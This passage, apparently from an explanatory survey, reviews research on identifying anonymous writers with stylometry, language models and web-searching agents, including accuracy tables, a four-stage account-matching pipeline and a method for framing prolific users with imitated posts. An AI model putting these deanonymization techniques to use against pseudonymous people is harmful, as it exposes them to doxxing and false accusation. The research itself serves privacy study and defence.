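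Accuracy depends heavily on the amount of text. Alonso-Fernandez, Belvisi and colleagues (2020), in *Forensic Writer Identification Using Microblogging Texts*, attributed batches of consecutive tweets by 93 of Britain's most influential tweeters. Using only the frequencies of letters, digits and symbols and counts of links, mentions, hashtags and quotations, they ranked the right person first in 99% of trials when they had 1,000 known tweets per person and batches of 1,000. With 100 known tweets and batches of 20, that fell to 54.9%. Adding features such as sentence length and three-letter sequences raised it to 70.0%, and the right person was among the first five 86.4% of the time. They tried many weights for combining the features and kept the best, apparently on the same trials, so 70.0% is probably a little high. A plain average of the features gave 66.6%.

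Matsubara, Matsugaya and colleagues (2026), in *Foundational Study on Authorship Attribution of Japanese Web Reviews for Actor Analysis*, varied the number of candidate reviewers on a Japanese shopping site from 2 to 1,000 while keeping the number of texts per reviewer fixed. With 1,000 candidates and 186 short reviews from each, the first guess was right about 51% of the time, and the right reviewer was among the first ten 74% of the time. With 100 candidates, increasing the number of reviews from 100 to 400 each raised the accuracy of a fine-tuned BERT from 76.6% to 86.2%. Matsubara and colleagues attribute most errors to stock phrases, short texts and dependence on topic. Accuracy also fell with more candidates in *PromptPrint* (2026), where the texts are prompts that people type to language models, from 76.9% with 100 users to 62.3% with 1,034.

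| Study | Candidates | Known texts per person | Text to attribute | First guess right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green and Sheppard | 2 | 60 tweets | 1 tweet | 92.4% |
| Green and Sheppard | 12 | 60 tweets | 1 tweet | 40.5% |
| Alonso-Fernandez and colleagues | 93 | 100 tweets | 20 tweets | 70.0% |
| Alonso-Fernandez and colleagues | 93 | 1,000 tweets | 1,000 tweets | 99% |
| Matsubara and colleagues | 100 | 320 reviews | 1 review | 86.2% |
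| Matsubara and colleagues | 1,000 | about 149 reviews | 1 review | about 51% |

For the reviews, the known texts are the four fifths that Matsubara and colleagues used for training in each round. Only rows from the same study are safe to compare. The software did better with 100 reviewers than with 12 financial tweeters because it had five times as many texts from each reviewer, and probably also because reviewers keep buying the same kinds of things.

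### Posts that staff wrote

Pethe and Skiena mention that PR agencies may run some of the 15 celebrity accounts they studied, but they did not try to separate the agencies' tweets from the celebrities' own. A correct answer therefore only shows which account a tweet came from.

*Analyzing Linguistic Differences between Owner and Staff Attributed Tweets* (Preoţiuc-Pietro and Devlin Marier, 2019) uses signatures as ground truth for who wrote a tweet. Some politicians follow Obama's example and sign the tweets they write themselves, for instance with their initials, while staff write the rest. The researchers searched Twitter profiles for phrases such as "tweets by me signed", checked the results by hand and kept 147 US politicians with 202,024 tweets, of which the politicians had signed 9,715 (4.8%). The researchers deleted the signatures and trained a logistic regression on the tweets' words,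 topics, emotions, length, posting time, likes and retweets.

The software's AUC, the probability that it ranks a random tweet by the owner above a random tweet by staff, was 0.872 when it had trained on other tweets from the same accounts and 0.741 for politicians who were not in its training data. Chance is 0.5. When the software used single words, its AUC fell from 0.857 to 0.649 between the two tests, whereas counts of broad categories such as pronouns and emotional words gave about 0.72 in both. The politicians' own tweets contained more congratulations and condolences, and 46% had a link, compared with 74% of the staff's tweets.

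An AUC of 0.741 is too low to identify the owner's tweets reliably when they make up only 4.8% of the total. If the scores of both kinds of tweet follow bell curves of equal width, the software could pick out 68% of the owner's tweets, but it would also pick out 32% of the staff's. Only about one in ten of the tweets it picked would be the owner's. With an AUC of 0.872, about one in six would be.

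The labels depend on politicians remembering to sign the tweets they write, since every unsigned tweet counts as written by staff. Preoţiuc-Pietro and Devlin Marier argue that politicians have little reason to sign tweets they didn't write, because being caught could do serious damage.

Obama is also one of Pethe and Skiena's 15 celebrities. Their classifier for his account was 96.6% accurate, and only Modi's did better. Yet human raters agreed with the software least on these two celebrities, at 55.8% and 60.5%. Perhaps the software had learned the writing style of each politician's office, while the raters had the politician himself in mind. This is only a guess, since there were just 20 raters for Obama and 11 for Modi.

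### Language models as judges

Large language models can do authorship verification from a few examples. In *Assessing Capabilities of Large Language Models in Social Media Analytics*, Davoudi, Thakkar and colleagues (2026) gave models a Twitter user's profile description and 20 older tweets, then asked whether that user had written another tweet. For each user, the models judged 20 newer tweets by the user and 20 by other people from the same period. Because the models also saw the profile description, this is not purely content-based inference. The study combined three ways of choosing users with five ways of choosing the other people's tweets, for 15 settings of 50 users each.

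GPT-4 had the highest average weighted F1, which averages the F1 of the two classes in proportion to their size, at 84.5%. Gemini 1.5 Pro reached 75.5%, DeepSeek-V3 75.1% and a simple TF-IDF comparison 65.1%. GPT-4 scored 93–95% when the other people's tweets were random, as in Pethe and Skiena's study, but 76–83% when they were on similar topics to the user's own. Gemini's scores fell from 84–87% to 57–72%. The celebrity classifiers would therefore probably have scored below 90.37% if they had been tested against, say, other pop stars' tweets about their tours.

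GPT-4's F1 was 89% on the users' own tweets but only 71% on other people's, partly because it accepted too many of those as the users' own. It also scored 85% on tweets posted after its training data ended, so memory of the test tweets doesn't explain its results. These models are old, and current ones would probably do better.

Small open models do much worse. In *Author Representation Strategies for Zero-Shot Authorship Attribution*, Habib, Adewumi and colleagues (2026) asked three of them to pick the author of a blog post from ten candidates, given one writing sample from each. The best result was 13 of 30 posts correct (43.3%). Comparing style features without a language model's judgement got 17 right, but only after the researchers had tried several settings on the same 30 posts. Habib and colleagues cite an earlier test with writing samples in which GPT-4 reached a weighted F1 of 84.5%.

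Another option is to measure style with ordinary software and have a language model weigh the measurements. Zhang and Zhang (2026) did this for news articles with GPT-4.1 in *Assessing Deanonymization Risks with Stylometry-Assisted LLM Agent*. Their method, SALA, computes features of two texts, such as average word length, sentence length, punctuation and the share of words that occur only once. It combines these with the model's own summary of the style in a prompt, and the model estimates how likely it is that the same person wrote both texts.

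In tests of SALA, half the articles came from the target authors and half from other journalists. With 500 known articles per author, SALA's F1 was 0.827 for one target, 0.595 for three and 0.363 for ten. With 10 known articles per author, these scores fell to 0.674 for one target and 0.312 for three. Without the measurements, GPT-4.1 reached 0.681 for one target and 0.198 for three, even with 500 articles. When GPT-4.1 had only a few articles to compare, its output repeatedly described two formal news stories as very different in style. News articles are much longer than tweets, so scores would probably be lower for posts.

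Zhang and Zhang also used the agent's explanations to disguise the texts. A plain paraphrase by a language model lowered the F1 for one target from 0.827 to 0.762. Rewriting the article to change the features the agent had relied on lowered the F1 to 0.561, close to the 0.5 their weakest method scored.

### From 15 accounts to millions

Pethe and Skiena's best classifiers were wrong on 9.6% of tweets. Twitter users were posting about 500 million tweets a day at the time. If the classifier for one celebrity wrongly accepted strangers' tweets at that rate, it would accept about 48 million of them every day. If the celebrity had posted ten tweets, the classifier would find about nine, mixed in with those 48 million.

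False matches also add up when there is one anonymous tweet and many possible authors. With 15 candidates and a classifier for each, one or two of the 14 wrong candidates would match on average. With a million candidates, about 96,000 would. More tweets from the same unknown writer would reduce this number, but getting down to a single false match would require an error rate of about one in a million. Pethe and Skiena tested on about 30,000 strangers' tweets in total, which is too few to show a rate that low. Even if their software had made no mistakes on them, the result would only suggest an error rate below about one in 10,000.

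Some people are also more likely than others to be falsely matched. Alipoormolabashi, Patel and Balasubramanian (2025), in *Quantifying Misattribution Unfairness in Authorship Attribution*, ranked 111,396 Reddit users by how similar their writing was to an unknown author's. Even with the most accurate of their five models, 4,290 users appeared in the top ten more than twice as often as they would in a random ranking. These users mostly had writing styles close to the average, so someone with an unremarkable style is more likely to become a false suspect.

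Closed-set tests also guarantee that the right answer is on the list. If Kit turned out to be the school librarian, closed-set software with a list of the sixty teachers would still name a teacher. In another test, Zhang and Zhang's agent had to find its own candidates, and its first guess was right for 7.8% of articles. Desai and colleagues found that the newest models can sometimes name an author without a list, but mainly when they have already learned the author's writing well.

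## Naming the writer of a single text

Without a list of candidates, a model has to name an author from what it learned in training. Desai and colleagues measured how often models name the right author on 18,677 texts. Their prompt asked for the author's name, or the username for Reddit comments, and told the model to answer even when unsure. They tested four commercial models (Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 from Anthropic, GPT-6.1 Sol from OpenAI and Gemini 4 Argon from Google) and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, an open-weight model that anyone can download and run.

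### Texts the models had not seen

To rule out recall of the test texts themselves, Desai and colleagues used only texts that were private or very new.

The private texts are peer reviews, in which researchers assess a paper, usually without its authors learning who they are. Most come from ICML 2020, a large machine-learning conference for which 3,342 people wrote 15,136 reviews. Hal Daumé III, one of the researchers, had been the conference's programme co-chair. He ran these tests himself, and his colleagues never saw the reviews. A smaller set contains 398 reviews that four of the researchers and two doctoral students had written for various conferences since 2015.

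The new texts are 1,258 Reddit comments, 206 stories and novel excerpts, 120 papers on language technology, and 1,559 reviews from journals that publish their reviewers' names. All of them appeared online after September 22, 2026, the day Anthropic released Opus 5.5. A release date is a safer limit than a model's official knowledge cutoff, because developers may keep training on newer material after that cutoff. Fable 5.2 has an official cutoff of June 2026, but it came out on November 9, about ten days after the collection ended, so its training could in principle have included some of the new texts. This concern doesn't apply to the ICML reviews, on which Fable 5.2 did even better.

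The researchers also deleted bylines, acknowledgements and reviewers' names. They discarded Reddit comments that contained the username, linked to a personal page or disclosed sensitive information, and kept only comments with at least 200 words of the user's own text. Kit's post about the ferry has 15 words, so these results provide little evidence about posts that short.

These precautions make it unlikely that the models had memorized the test texts. But a model could still have learned from thousands of earlier comments by the same user, and the results suggest that the models identify the writer mostly from such comments.

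### How often each model was right

The table gives the share of answered texts for which each model named the right person or account. For a paper, naming any one of its authors counted as correct.

| Texts | Number | Fable 5.2 | Opus 5.5 | Gemini 4 Argon | GPT-6.1 Sol | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICML 2020 reviews | 15,136 | 55.5% | 48.8% | 37.7% | 22.3% | 5.4% |
| Researchers' own reviews | 398 | 56.0% | 41.2% | 40.7% | 9.3% | 2.5% |
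| Published reviews | 1,559 | 21.4% | 15.2% | 16.9% | 13.0% | 5.7% |
| Papers | 120 | 46.2% | 34.7% | 31.7% | 22.5% | 7.6% |
| Stories | 206 | 32.0% | 19.9% | 18.7% | 22.8% | 2.4% |
| Reddit comments | 1,258 | 31.1% | 16.8% | 10.0% | 5.2% | 5.3% |

Fable 5.2 was the most accurate model on every set, and on Reddit it was right almost twice as often as Opus 5.5, which is less than two months older. The open-weight model scored below 8% on every set. If the researchers had used exact matching for the ICML reviews, as they did for the other sets, Fable 5.2 would have scored 50.2% on them.

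The low scores on published reviews are partly due to AI-written text. Pangram, a commercial AI-text detector, labelled 770 of the 1,559 reviews as AI-generated and 571 as human-written. Fable 5.2 named the reviewer for 3.5% of the reviews labelled AI-generated and 45.4% of those labelled human-written.

In the Reddit scores, a correct answer is a username, not a legal name. Reddit shows the username next to every comment, so a correct answer reveals nothing new about that comment. The risk is to people who also write without that username, for instance from a second account or on another site. Desai and colleagues did not test these cases, which may be harder because people may use a second account to write about different things. Lermen and colleagues attempted the further task of linking usernames to legal names.

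### Active and famous writers

Accuracy depends heavily on how much a writer has published. Desai and colleagues counted each Reddit user's posts and comments in the same subreddit (a forum on one topic) from June 2025 to May 2026. For the stories, they used the total number of reader ratings of the author's books on Goodreads.

| Writer | Texts | Fable 5.2 | Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit, no posts in the subreddit | 47 | 2.1% | 0.0% |
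| Reddit, 1–50 posts | 569 | 12.8% | 7.2% |
| Reddit, 51–200 posts | 254 | 33.1% | 18.4% |
| Reddit, 201–500 posts | 223 | 53.6% | 29.0% |
| Reddit, more than 500 posts | 165 | 68.9% | 36.0% |
| Story, author not on Goodreads | 71 | 4.2% | 0.0% |
| Story, fewer than 100 ratings | 39 | 17.9% | 2.6% |
| Story, 100–999 ratings | 34 | 23.5% | 8.8% |
| Story, 1,000–10,000 ratings | 28 | 50.0% | 21.4% |
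| Story, more than 10,000 ratings | 34 | 100% | 91% |

The 2.1% for inactive Reddit users represents one comment out of 47. About half of the comments came from users with at most 50 posts in the subreddit, and Fable 5.2 named the writer of about 12% of those comments. Very active users also contributed more comments to the sample, which raises the overall rate to 31%. If every user counts equally, the average is 24%, and Fable 5.2 named 26% of the 860 users at least once.

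The sample does not represent Reddit as a whole either. The researchers had Claude pick subreddits likely to have enough long recent posts. Accuracy varied widely among the 32 it picked. It was 13% in r/AskAnthropology, 50% in r/ProgrammingLanguages and 79% in r/cpp, a C++ programming forum. Desai and colleagues suggest that AI companies may train more on programming forums to improve their models' coding.

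AI companies don't publish their training data, so Desai and colleagues estimated whether a model had learned a particular person's writing by asking it to rate its familiarity with that person from 0 to 3. They did this in a separate prompt that contained only the name or username, and averaged two ratings. Opus 5.5 named the user behind 173 of 397 comments (43.6%) from accounts it had rated 1.5 or higher, and 35 of 840 (4.2%) from the others. The ratings separated the accounts that Opus 5.5 could name from those it couldn't with an AUC of 0.89, compared with 0.78 for the number of posts.

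One model's ratings also predict another model's results. Opus 5.5 named 35.1% of the reviewers that Gemini 4 Argon had rated as familiar and 4.5% of those it had not. This suggests that the ratings reflect how much material by or about a person is online. Academic standing seems to matter less. For ICML reviewers, Fable 5.2's accuracy correlated at 0.31 with how often a reviewer's name appeared near the name of a machine-learning conference in Dolma, a public collection of training text. It correlated at 0.13 with the number of papers the reviewer had published and at 0.11 with citations.

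A worried writer could ask a model for such a rating, but a low one does not guarantee anonymity. On Reddit, 70 of Argon's 126 correct answers were for accounts it had rated below 1.5.

Longer reasoning helps most with writers whom the model knows slightly. Commercial models have a setting for reasoning effort, which controls how much intermediate text the model generates before it answers. Desai and colleagues varied it for 442 comments from 216 accounts:

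| Fable 5.2's familiarity with the account | Lowest effort | Highest effort |
|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar (0–0.5) | 0.0% | 7.7% |
| A little familiar (0.75–1.5) | 8.0% | 38.2% |
| Moderately familiar (1.75–2.5) | 69.7% | 84.9% |
| Very familiar (2.75–3) | 88.1% | 89.0% |

The increase from 8.0% to 38.2% is based on a small group of accounts. Only 19 had valid answers at both settings, and for those the gain was larger, from 8.4% to 44.2%. Opus 5.5 and Argon also improved most on accounts they rated a little familiar, by 21 and 12 percentage points. Occasional contributors may therefore be harder to name only because most people would not pay for the longest reasoning.

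### Clues in the text

Each model listed its evidence, with quotations, before it gave a name. When Fable 5.2 correctly named Joyce Carol Oates as the author of "Lost Child", which *The New Yorker* published in September 2026, it cited sentences without subjects, sentences that begin with "For", and menacing speech without quotation marks. It gave "this particular pairing of syntax and subject matter" as the deciding factor and stated 93% confidence. A reviewer for *Nature Sustainability* was easier to identify by expertise. The reviewer described themselves as a wellbeing researcher, discussed a specialist question about income and happiness, and used British spelling. Fable 5.2 named the right person with a stated confidence of 27%.

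These explanations are plausible, but they may not show what led the model to the name. Gemini 4 Argon, using Google Search, checked 5,414 factual claims from four models' explanations and found support for 95.9%. However, Argon was one of the four models, and a claim about a researcher's career can be true without having influenced the guess.

The clearest clue is a writer's reference to their own work. Only 106 of the 1,559 published reviews had one, and Fable 5.2 named the reviewer in 80% of these, compared with 17% of the others. Fable 5.2 also did better on longer stories, naming the writer of 4 of the 29 stories under 500 words and 13 of the 30 over 4,000 words, although the longer stories may also have had better-known authors.

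The models may simply be working out who is an expert on the topic. Desai and colleagues tested this on 34 papers that Pangram labelled as human-written. They asked Opus 5.5 to name one junior and one senior researcher who work on each paper's problem, and counted the answer as right if either was an author.

- With five keywords about the topic, it named an author of 12% of the papers.
- With the title and abstract, it named an author of 53%.
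- With the full text and the question of who wrote it, the figure was 76%.

An abstract is therefore enough to identify an author of about half of these papers, so a large part of the 76% may come from matching topics to the people who work on them. Topic helps much less in identifying peer reviewers. Opus 5.5 named the reviewer in 2.0% of 789 cases from the title and abstract of the reviewed paper, and in 28.4% from the review itself. Neither test separates style from content, because the full text of a review contains both the reviewer's phrasing and opinions.

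A list of candidates makes naming the writer easier. ICML had published the names of 3,672 of its reviewers, and when Desai and colleagues added that list to the prompt, Fable 5.2's accuracy on 2,000 reviews rose from 55.4% to 76.1%. The maximum possible score was 84.1%, because some reviewers had opted out of the list. In the closed-set tests by Zhang and Zhang, GPT-4.1 had trouble with ten candidates, but it had to compare writing samples and could not rely on prior knowledge of the candidates' work.

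### How far to trust a name

Each answer came with a stated confidence, which Desai and colleagues compared with the results on the four sets of new texts:

| Model | Right overall | Answers with confidence of 25% or more | Share of those that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.2 | 27.0% | 25.0% | 86.6% |
| Opus 5.5 | 16.9% | 18.1% | 76.2% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 14.8% | 26.7% | 52.6% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 10.9% | 16.0% | 52.2% |
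| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 5.4% | 72.0% | 7.4% |

The two Claude models, Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5, understate their confidence, so answers they give with 25% confidence are right much more than a quarter of the time. Someone who acted only on Fable 5.2's answers at that level would get about 80% of all its right answers. DeepSeek's stated confidence is useless for deciding which answers to act on, because it averaged 43%, about eight times its accuracy.

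Desai and colleagues conclude that the strongest model's confident answers are hardly ever wrong, but that depends on whose texts the model is given. Their sample includes many active and well-known writers, and precision falls when such writers are rare. Suppose Fable 5.2 could name the writers of only 1% of texts, instead of 27%. Of 100,000 texts, it would then name the writer correctly, with a confidence of 25% or more, for about 800. In the tests, it gave a confident wrong answer for about 4.6% of the texts it couldn't attribute. At that rate it would produce some 4,500 confident wrong names, and only about 15% of its confident answers would be right. This estimate is probably too pessimistic, since the model may be less confident about obscure writers, but the 87% precision measured in the tests does not carry over to a random collection of posts.

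Another check is to ask the model the same question several times. Over five runs on Reddit comments, Fable 5.2's accuracy stayed between 29.9% and 31.1%, but its wrong answers usually changed from run to run. It gave the same username all five times for 404 of the 1,240 comments, and was right on 310 of those (77%). It was wrong all five times on 784 comments.

Even a consistent and confident answer doesn't prove who wrote a text, because the text may be an imitation. Desai and colleagues had Opus 5.5 write two comments in the style of each of 565 Reddit accounts, using only the username and the subreddit, and then asked it who had written them. It attributed at least one fake to the imitated user for 74 of the 166 accounts that it rated as familiar and had named from real comments, but for none of the 149 accounts that it neither rated as familiar nor had named. Someone could therefore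 frame a prolific user with a text that the model would attribute to that user, though the test did not show whether human readers would believe that the user wrote it.

### Invented authors

A model that has to answer will produce a name even if it has no evidence. In *Dreaming Up Authors*, Zhong, Yirga and colleagues (2026) studied this with a simpler task, giving three older models (GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5) the title and year of each of 9,108 scientific papers and asking who wrote it. The papers came from eight fields and ranged from uncited to very famous.

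They scored each answer with

$$\text{error rate} = \frac{H+U}{M+H+U},$$

where $M$ is the number of correct names, $H$ the number of wrong names and $U$ the number of real authors left out. If a paper has three authors and the model gives two of them plus a stranger, the error rate is (1 + 1) / (2 + 1 + 1), or 50%.

For papers with at most two citations, the error rate was above 98% for all three models. For the most cited papers, it was 36% for GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 and 17% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Each doubling of a paper's citations reduced the odds of error by about a third. The models also added co-authors to single-author papers, giving 2.5 names on average, of which 2.3 were wrong.

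The models had learned more than these answers suggest. When Zhong and colleagues gave GPT-4o four complete author lists to choose from, it picked the right one far more often than it could name the authors unaided. For the least cited papers, it scored 79% after correction for guessing. They conclude that when GPT-4o fails to name the authors, it has usually learned the names but can't retrieve them. That would also fit the gains that Fable 5.2 made with the list of ICML reviewers and with longer reasoning. But GPT-4o may sometimes have picked the list whose names seemed to fit the title's subject, without having learned who wrote the paper. Its score dropped, but stayed far above chance, when one of the wrong lists replaced an author with a real collaborator of the first author.

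The prompt did not allow "don't know" as an answer, so a model allowed to decline would probably invent fewer names. Desai and colleagues' prompt also pushed for an answer and led to many wrong accusations. In one test with 500 Reddit comments, Fable 5.2 returned a username for 480 and was right for 181. Most of the other 299 answers would have pointed to the wrong user or to an account that may not exist.

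### Paraphrasing, deletion and refusals

To test whether a writer can avoid being named, Desai and colleagues had Gemini 4 Argon rewrite each text twice, making the style less identifiable but keeping the content. They then had Opus 5.5 and Argon name the authors again and averaged the two results. They did not rewrite the ICML reviews or test Fable 5.2 on the rewritten texts.

| Texts | Opus 5.5, original | Opus 5.5, rewritten | Argon, original | Argon, rewritten |
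|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers' own reviews | 41.2% | 15.6% | 40.7% | 14.9% |
| Reddit comments | 16.8% | 10.4% | 10.0% | 6.9% |
| Published reviews | 20.8% | 14.8% | 23.5% | 15.2% |
| Stories | 20.1% | 16.3% | 18.6% | 15.8% |
| Papers | 34.7% | 31.4% | 31.7% | 25.0% |

On Reddit, rewriting removed a little over a third of Opus 5.5's right answers. It protected writers' anonymity much more in the researchers' own reviews and hardly at all in papers, whose subject and argument stay the same when the wording changes. It also gave famous writers little protection. Opus 5.5 rated the writers of 34 stories as very familiar, and it named the right writer for 32 of those stories before rewriting and 27.5 on average afterwards.

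Rewriting posts one at a time also leaves habits that show up across an account's whole history. Ma, Squicciarini and Rajtmajer (2026), in *Aggregation-Aware Synthetic Text Generation Against Authorship Re-Identification*, designed software that chooses the rewrites together. It first reduces each post to a more abstract version, then has a language model write several new versions from that, and discards the half that are closest in style to the original. It then divides the user's posts into two bundles and picks a version $c$ for each post that gives a low value of

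$$L(c) = \alpha\, s_{\text{partner}}(c) - (1-\alpha)\, s_{\text{crowd}}(c).$$

$s_{\text{partner}}$ is the bundle's similarity to the same user's other bundle, $s_{\text{crowd}}$ is its similarity to the nearest bundles by other users, and $\alpha$ sets the balance between them. With $\alpha = 0.5$, a version with $s_{\text{partner}} = 0.8$ and $s_{\text{crowd}} = 0.6$ scores 0.1, and one with 0.6 and 0.7 scores −0.05. The software would choose the second because its score is lower. This makes the user's posts less similar to each other and more similar to other people's.

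Ma and colleagues tested a method that rewrites posts to hide who wrote them, using 250 Reddit users who had written about financial hardship and 250 bloggers. Software ranked the 250 users in each group by how similar their writing was to a bundle of posts. With eight original Reddit posts per bundle, the right user was always in the top eight. With a single rewritten post, the right user was in the top eight 2.9% of the time, no better than chance (8 out of 250, or 3.2%). With 16 rewritten blog posts, the figure was 61.4%, compared with 83.6% and 94.0% for two earlier rewriting methods. The method therefore hides the author of one post well but only makes long posting histories harder to link.

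The attacking software in these tests compared texts with each other and did not name authors from memory, so the method's effect on a model like Fable 5.2 is unknown. Ma and colleagues also warn that text resembling other users' writing may lead to false accusations against those users.

Desai and colleagues argue that deleting old posts does not remove anything from an already trained model, but they base this on how the models work and did not test it. Deletion might reduce what future models learn, but only if their developers collect the data again instead of reusing older copies.

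Companies could also train their models to refuse. Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 refused most often, but on fewer than 2% of documents through the programming interface. Refusals were much more common in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, where Fable 5.2 gave no answer for 323 of the 1,258 Reddit comments, compared with 14 through the interface. In the test with 500 comments, it returned 291 usernames in Claude Code, 145 of them right, compared with 480 through the interface, 181 of them right. The refusals prevented far more wrong answers than right ones. Most refusals cited the harm of naming the wrong person, and few mentioned the writer's privacy. Desai and colleagues told Anthropic and OpenAI about their findings before publishing them.

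## Matching a pseudonymous profile to a named person

Most people have published too little for a model to name them from memory alone, the task Desai and colleagues tested. But an account's posts also contain facts about its owner, and software can search for a named person who fits them. The account slackwater_kit mentions Halifax, history essays, a viola and a divorce. A school's staff page and an amateur orchestra's concert programme could together cover all but the divorce.

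Lermen and colleagues measured how often matching succeeds in three situations: finding the name of a pseudonymous account's owner, finding a named person's pseudonymous account, and linking two pseudonymous accounts that have the same owner.

### The Netflix Prize attack

Netflix released a large set of film ratings for a public contest, with the customers' names removed. In 2008 Arvind Narayanan and Vitaly Shmatikov matched some of those customers to public profiles on the film site IMDb. They compared ratings film by film, allowing small differences in score and date, and gave more weight to rarely rated films. They accepted the best match only if it clearly stood out from the others.

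Lermen and colleagues adapted this method as a classical baseline. To compare Hacker News with LinkedIn, they replaced films with 332 professional attributes, such as employers, schools, cities and programming languages. To score two people, the software adds up the weights of the attributes they share and divides by the total weight of all the attributes that either of them has. An attribute that $c$ users have gets the weight

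$$w = \frac{1}{\log(1+c)}.$$ If 30,000 users know Python and four have worked for a certain small company, the weights are 0.10 and 0.62. Sharing that employer counts about six times as much as sharing Python.

The attack needs data in columns, which posts don't provide, so a skilled person had to read them. Pseudonymous users could be identified in theory, but the expense protected most of them. Lermen and colleagues call this protection practical obscurity.

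Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, reran the Netflix attack with AI agents, which are language models that use tools to carry out tasks in several steps. For each target, they took a few ratings, changed about half of the scores by one star, shifted the dates by up to three weeks, and had the software look for the customer among 1,000. With eight ratings, the classical method identified 98% to 99% of targets and OpenAI's GPT-5 identified 99%. With two, the classical method identified 56% to 60%, GPT-5 79% and Anthropic's Claude 4.5 53%. Language models therefore add little when the data are already structured and plentiful. Their main advantage is that they can turn ordinary posts into such data.

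### Agents that search the web

Lermen and colleagues first tested a web-searching agent on 338 Hacker News users who had linked to their LinkedIn pages. A language model summarised each user's posts. The researchers removed details that would lead straight to the user in a web search but kept those that fit many people, such as a university or an interest in chess.

The test was repeated with 25 academics on Reddit whose usernames revealed their real names and 36 Reddit users who had posted their LinkedIn pages to get advice on a résumé. The fourth group in the table is scientists whose names Anthropic had withheld.

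| Targets | Profiles | Right | Wrong | No answer | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacker News users | 338 | 226 | 25 | 86 | 90% | 67% |
| Academics on Reddit | 25 | 13 | 5 | 7 | 72% | 52% |
| Career-advice seekers on Reddit | 36 | 9 | 1 | 26 | 90% | 25% |
| Interviewed scientists | 33 | 9 | 2 | 22 | 82% | 27% |

For Hacker News, precision is 226 / (226 + 25), or 90%, and recall is 226 / 338, or 67%. The published counts add up to 337, but the missing profile would not change either rounded percentage. The Reddit groups are too small for precise rates. With 13 right answers out of 18, the true precision for academics could plausibly be from 49% to 88%. The career-advice seekers were harder to find, probably because many wrote about software in general and never mentioned an employer or a project.

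Each profile cost $1 to $4 to investigate, which works out to about $1.50 to $6 per correct name on Hacker News and $4 to $16 per correct name among the career-advice seekers.

The scientists come from the Anthropic Interviewer dataset, 1,250 interviews about AI at work that Anthropic published after removing direct identifiers. Of the 125 interviews with scientists, Lermen and colleagues used the 33 in which the scientist discussed past research. The agent named 11 people. The researchers checked the names by hand, judged nine to be right and found that two contradicted the transcript. No list of the participants exists to confirm their judgments.

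Other researchers have repeated the test, with similar results and the same problem. Tianshi Li of Northeastern University had already matched six of 24 scientists. Ko and colleagues also found six, but can't tell whether they are the same people, because nobody publishes the names. In *AgentDoxx*, Wen and Li (2026) searched all 1,250 interviews and counted 43 matches, or 3.4%, accepting a name only if it came up in at least three of four runs. Such repetition is weak evidence that a match is correct, since Fable 5.2 sometimes gave the same wrong username five times out of five.

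To get ground truth, Wen and Li generated 822 artificial interviews based on the public web pages of real people who had introduced themselves on Reddit. Human judges could not tell these interviews from real ones. The five best of 15 model configurations named the right person in 47–48% of cases. For the six strongest configurations with web search, keeping only the answers a model marked as highly confident raised precision from 18–45% to 89–97%.

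Some of these answers came from memory. Without web access, three open-weight models still named 15% to 28% of the people. Lermen and colleagues argue that memory can't fully explain their own results, because longer reasoning improved them. That is weak evidence, since Desai and colleagues found that longer reasoning also helps models name authors without search.

### Four stages

An agent's score combines the effects of its language model and its search engine. To measure the language model's contribution separately, Lermen and colleagues built a second system that searches a fixed pool of profiles in four stages. Each stage can run with or without a language model.

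- **Extract.** A language model reduces a person's posts to a short description of identifying facts. From Kit's posts, it might keep "history teacher, plays the viola, lives in Halifax".
- **Search.** Software turns each description into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar content. It then shortlists the candidates whose embeddings are closest to the target's.
- **Reason.** A language model compares the shortlisted candidates with the target and picks one. In some tests it could also decline, and a stronger model checked the pick.
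- **Calibrate.** Each pick gets a confidence score, and the system answers only above a chosen threshold.

For the last stage, the simplest score is the one the checking model states. Lermen and colleagues also tried a tournament in which a model repeatedly looked at two proposed matches and chose the more plausible one. The results update a rating $r$ for each match under the Bradley–Terry model, in which match $i$ beats match $j$ with probability

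$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{r_i}{r_i + r_j}.$$

A match rated 3 should beat one rated 1 three times out of four. A tournament needs many targets at once, so it suits someone unmasking thousands of accounts but not someone looking for a single account.

### Recall when almost every answer must be right

Lermen and colleagues tested the search for a named person's account with 987 LinkedIn profiles. They looked for each person among about 89,000 Hacker News users, and every person had an account in that pool.

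| Method | Recall at 90% precision | Recall at 99% precision |
|---|---|---|
| Classical baseline | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Search alone | 26.3% | 4.4% |
| Search and low-effort reasoning | 55.0% | 36.0% |
| Search and high-effort reasoning | 54.2% | 45.1% |

At 99% precision, the best system found about 445 of the 987 people and made about four wrong matches. The classical method found one. Search alone shortlists the right account far more often than it identifies it with high confidence, so most of the gain at high precision comes from the reasoning stage.

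Elsewhere in the paper, Lermen and colleagues give 33.0% instead of 45.1% for what seems to be the same test. The difference may arise because only a few mistakes determine the confidence threshold. With about 450 answers, 99% precision allows only four wrong ones, so one or two extra confident mistakes would raise the threshold and exclude many correct answers.

The film test was much harder. It used 9,781 Reddit users who had written both in r/movies, the largest general film forum, and in at least one of five smaller film forums. The system received only which films each user had discussed, when, and how much the user seemed to like them. It had to match each user's activity in r/movies to their activity in the smaller forums. Recall was 8.5% at 90% precision and 2.8% at 99% precision. The classical method's recall was 0% at 99% precision.

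Users who had written more were much easier to match. At 90% precision, the system matched 3.1% of users whose two halves had one film in common, 8.4% of those with two to four, 23.2% of those with five to nine and 48.1% of those with ten or more. Nearly half of the users were in the one-film group. The researchers left out users with no films in common, whom no method based on films could match.

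In the last test, Lermen and colleagues split Reddit users' histories into earlier and later halves separated by a year, then tried to find the matches for 5,000 earlier halves among 10,000 later ones. Recall at 99% precision was 0.2% for the classical method, 16.0% for search alone, 20.3% with reasoning added, and 38.4% with the tournament added as well. The search stage passed only its first 15 results to the model, and these included the right profile for only about 80% of users, so the later stages could not identify the rest.

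Wen and Li found the same limit for agents on the open web. Once a target's name appeared in the search results, the agents gave the right answer 91.2% of the time, but even the best configuration retrieved the name for only 53.3% of the interviews.

### Larger pools and missing matches

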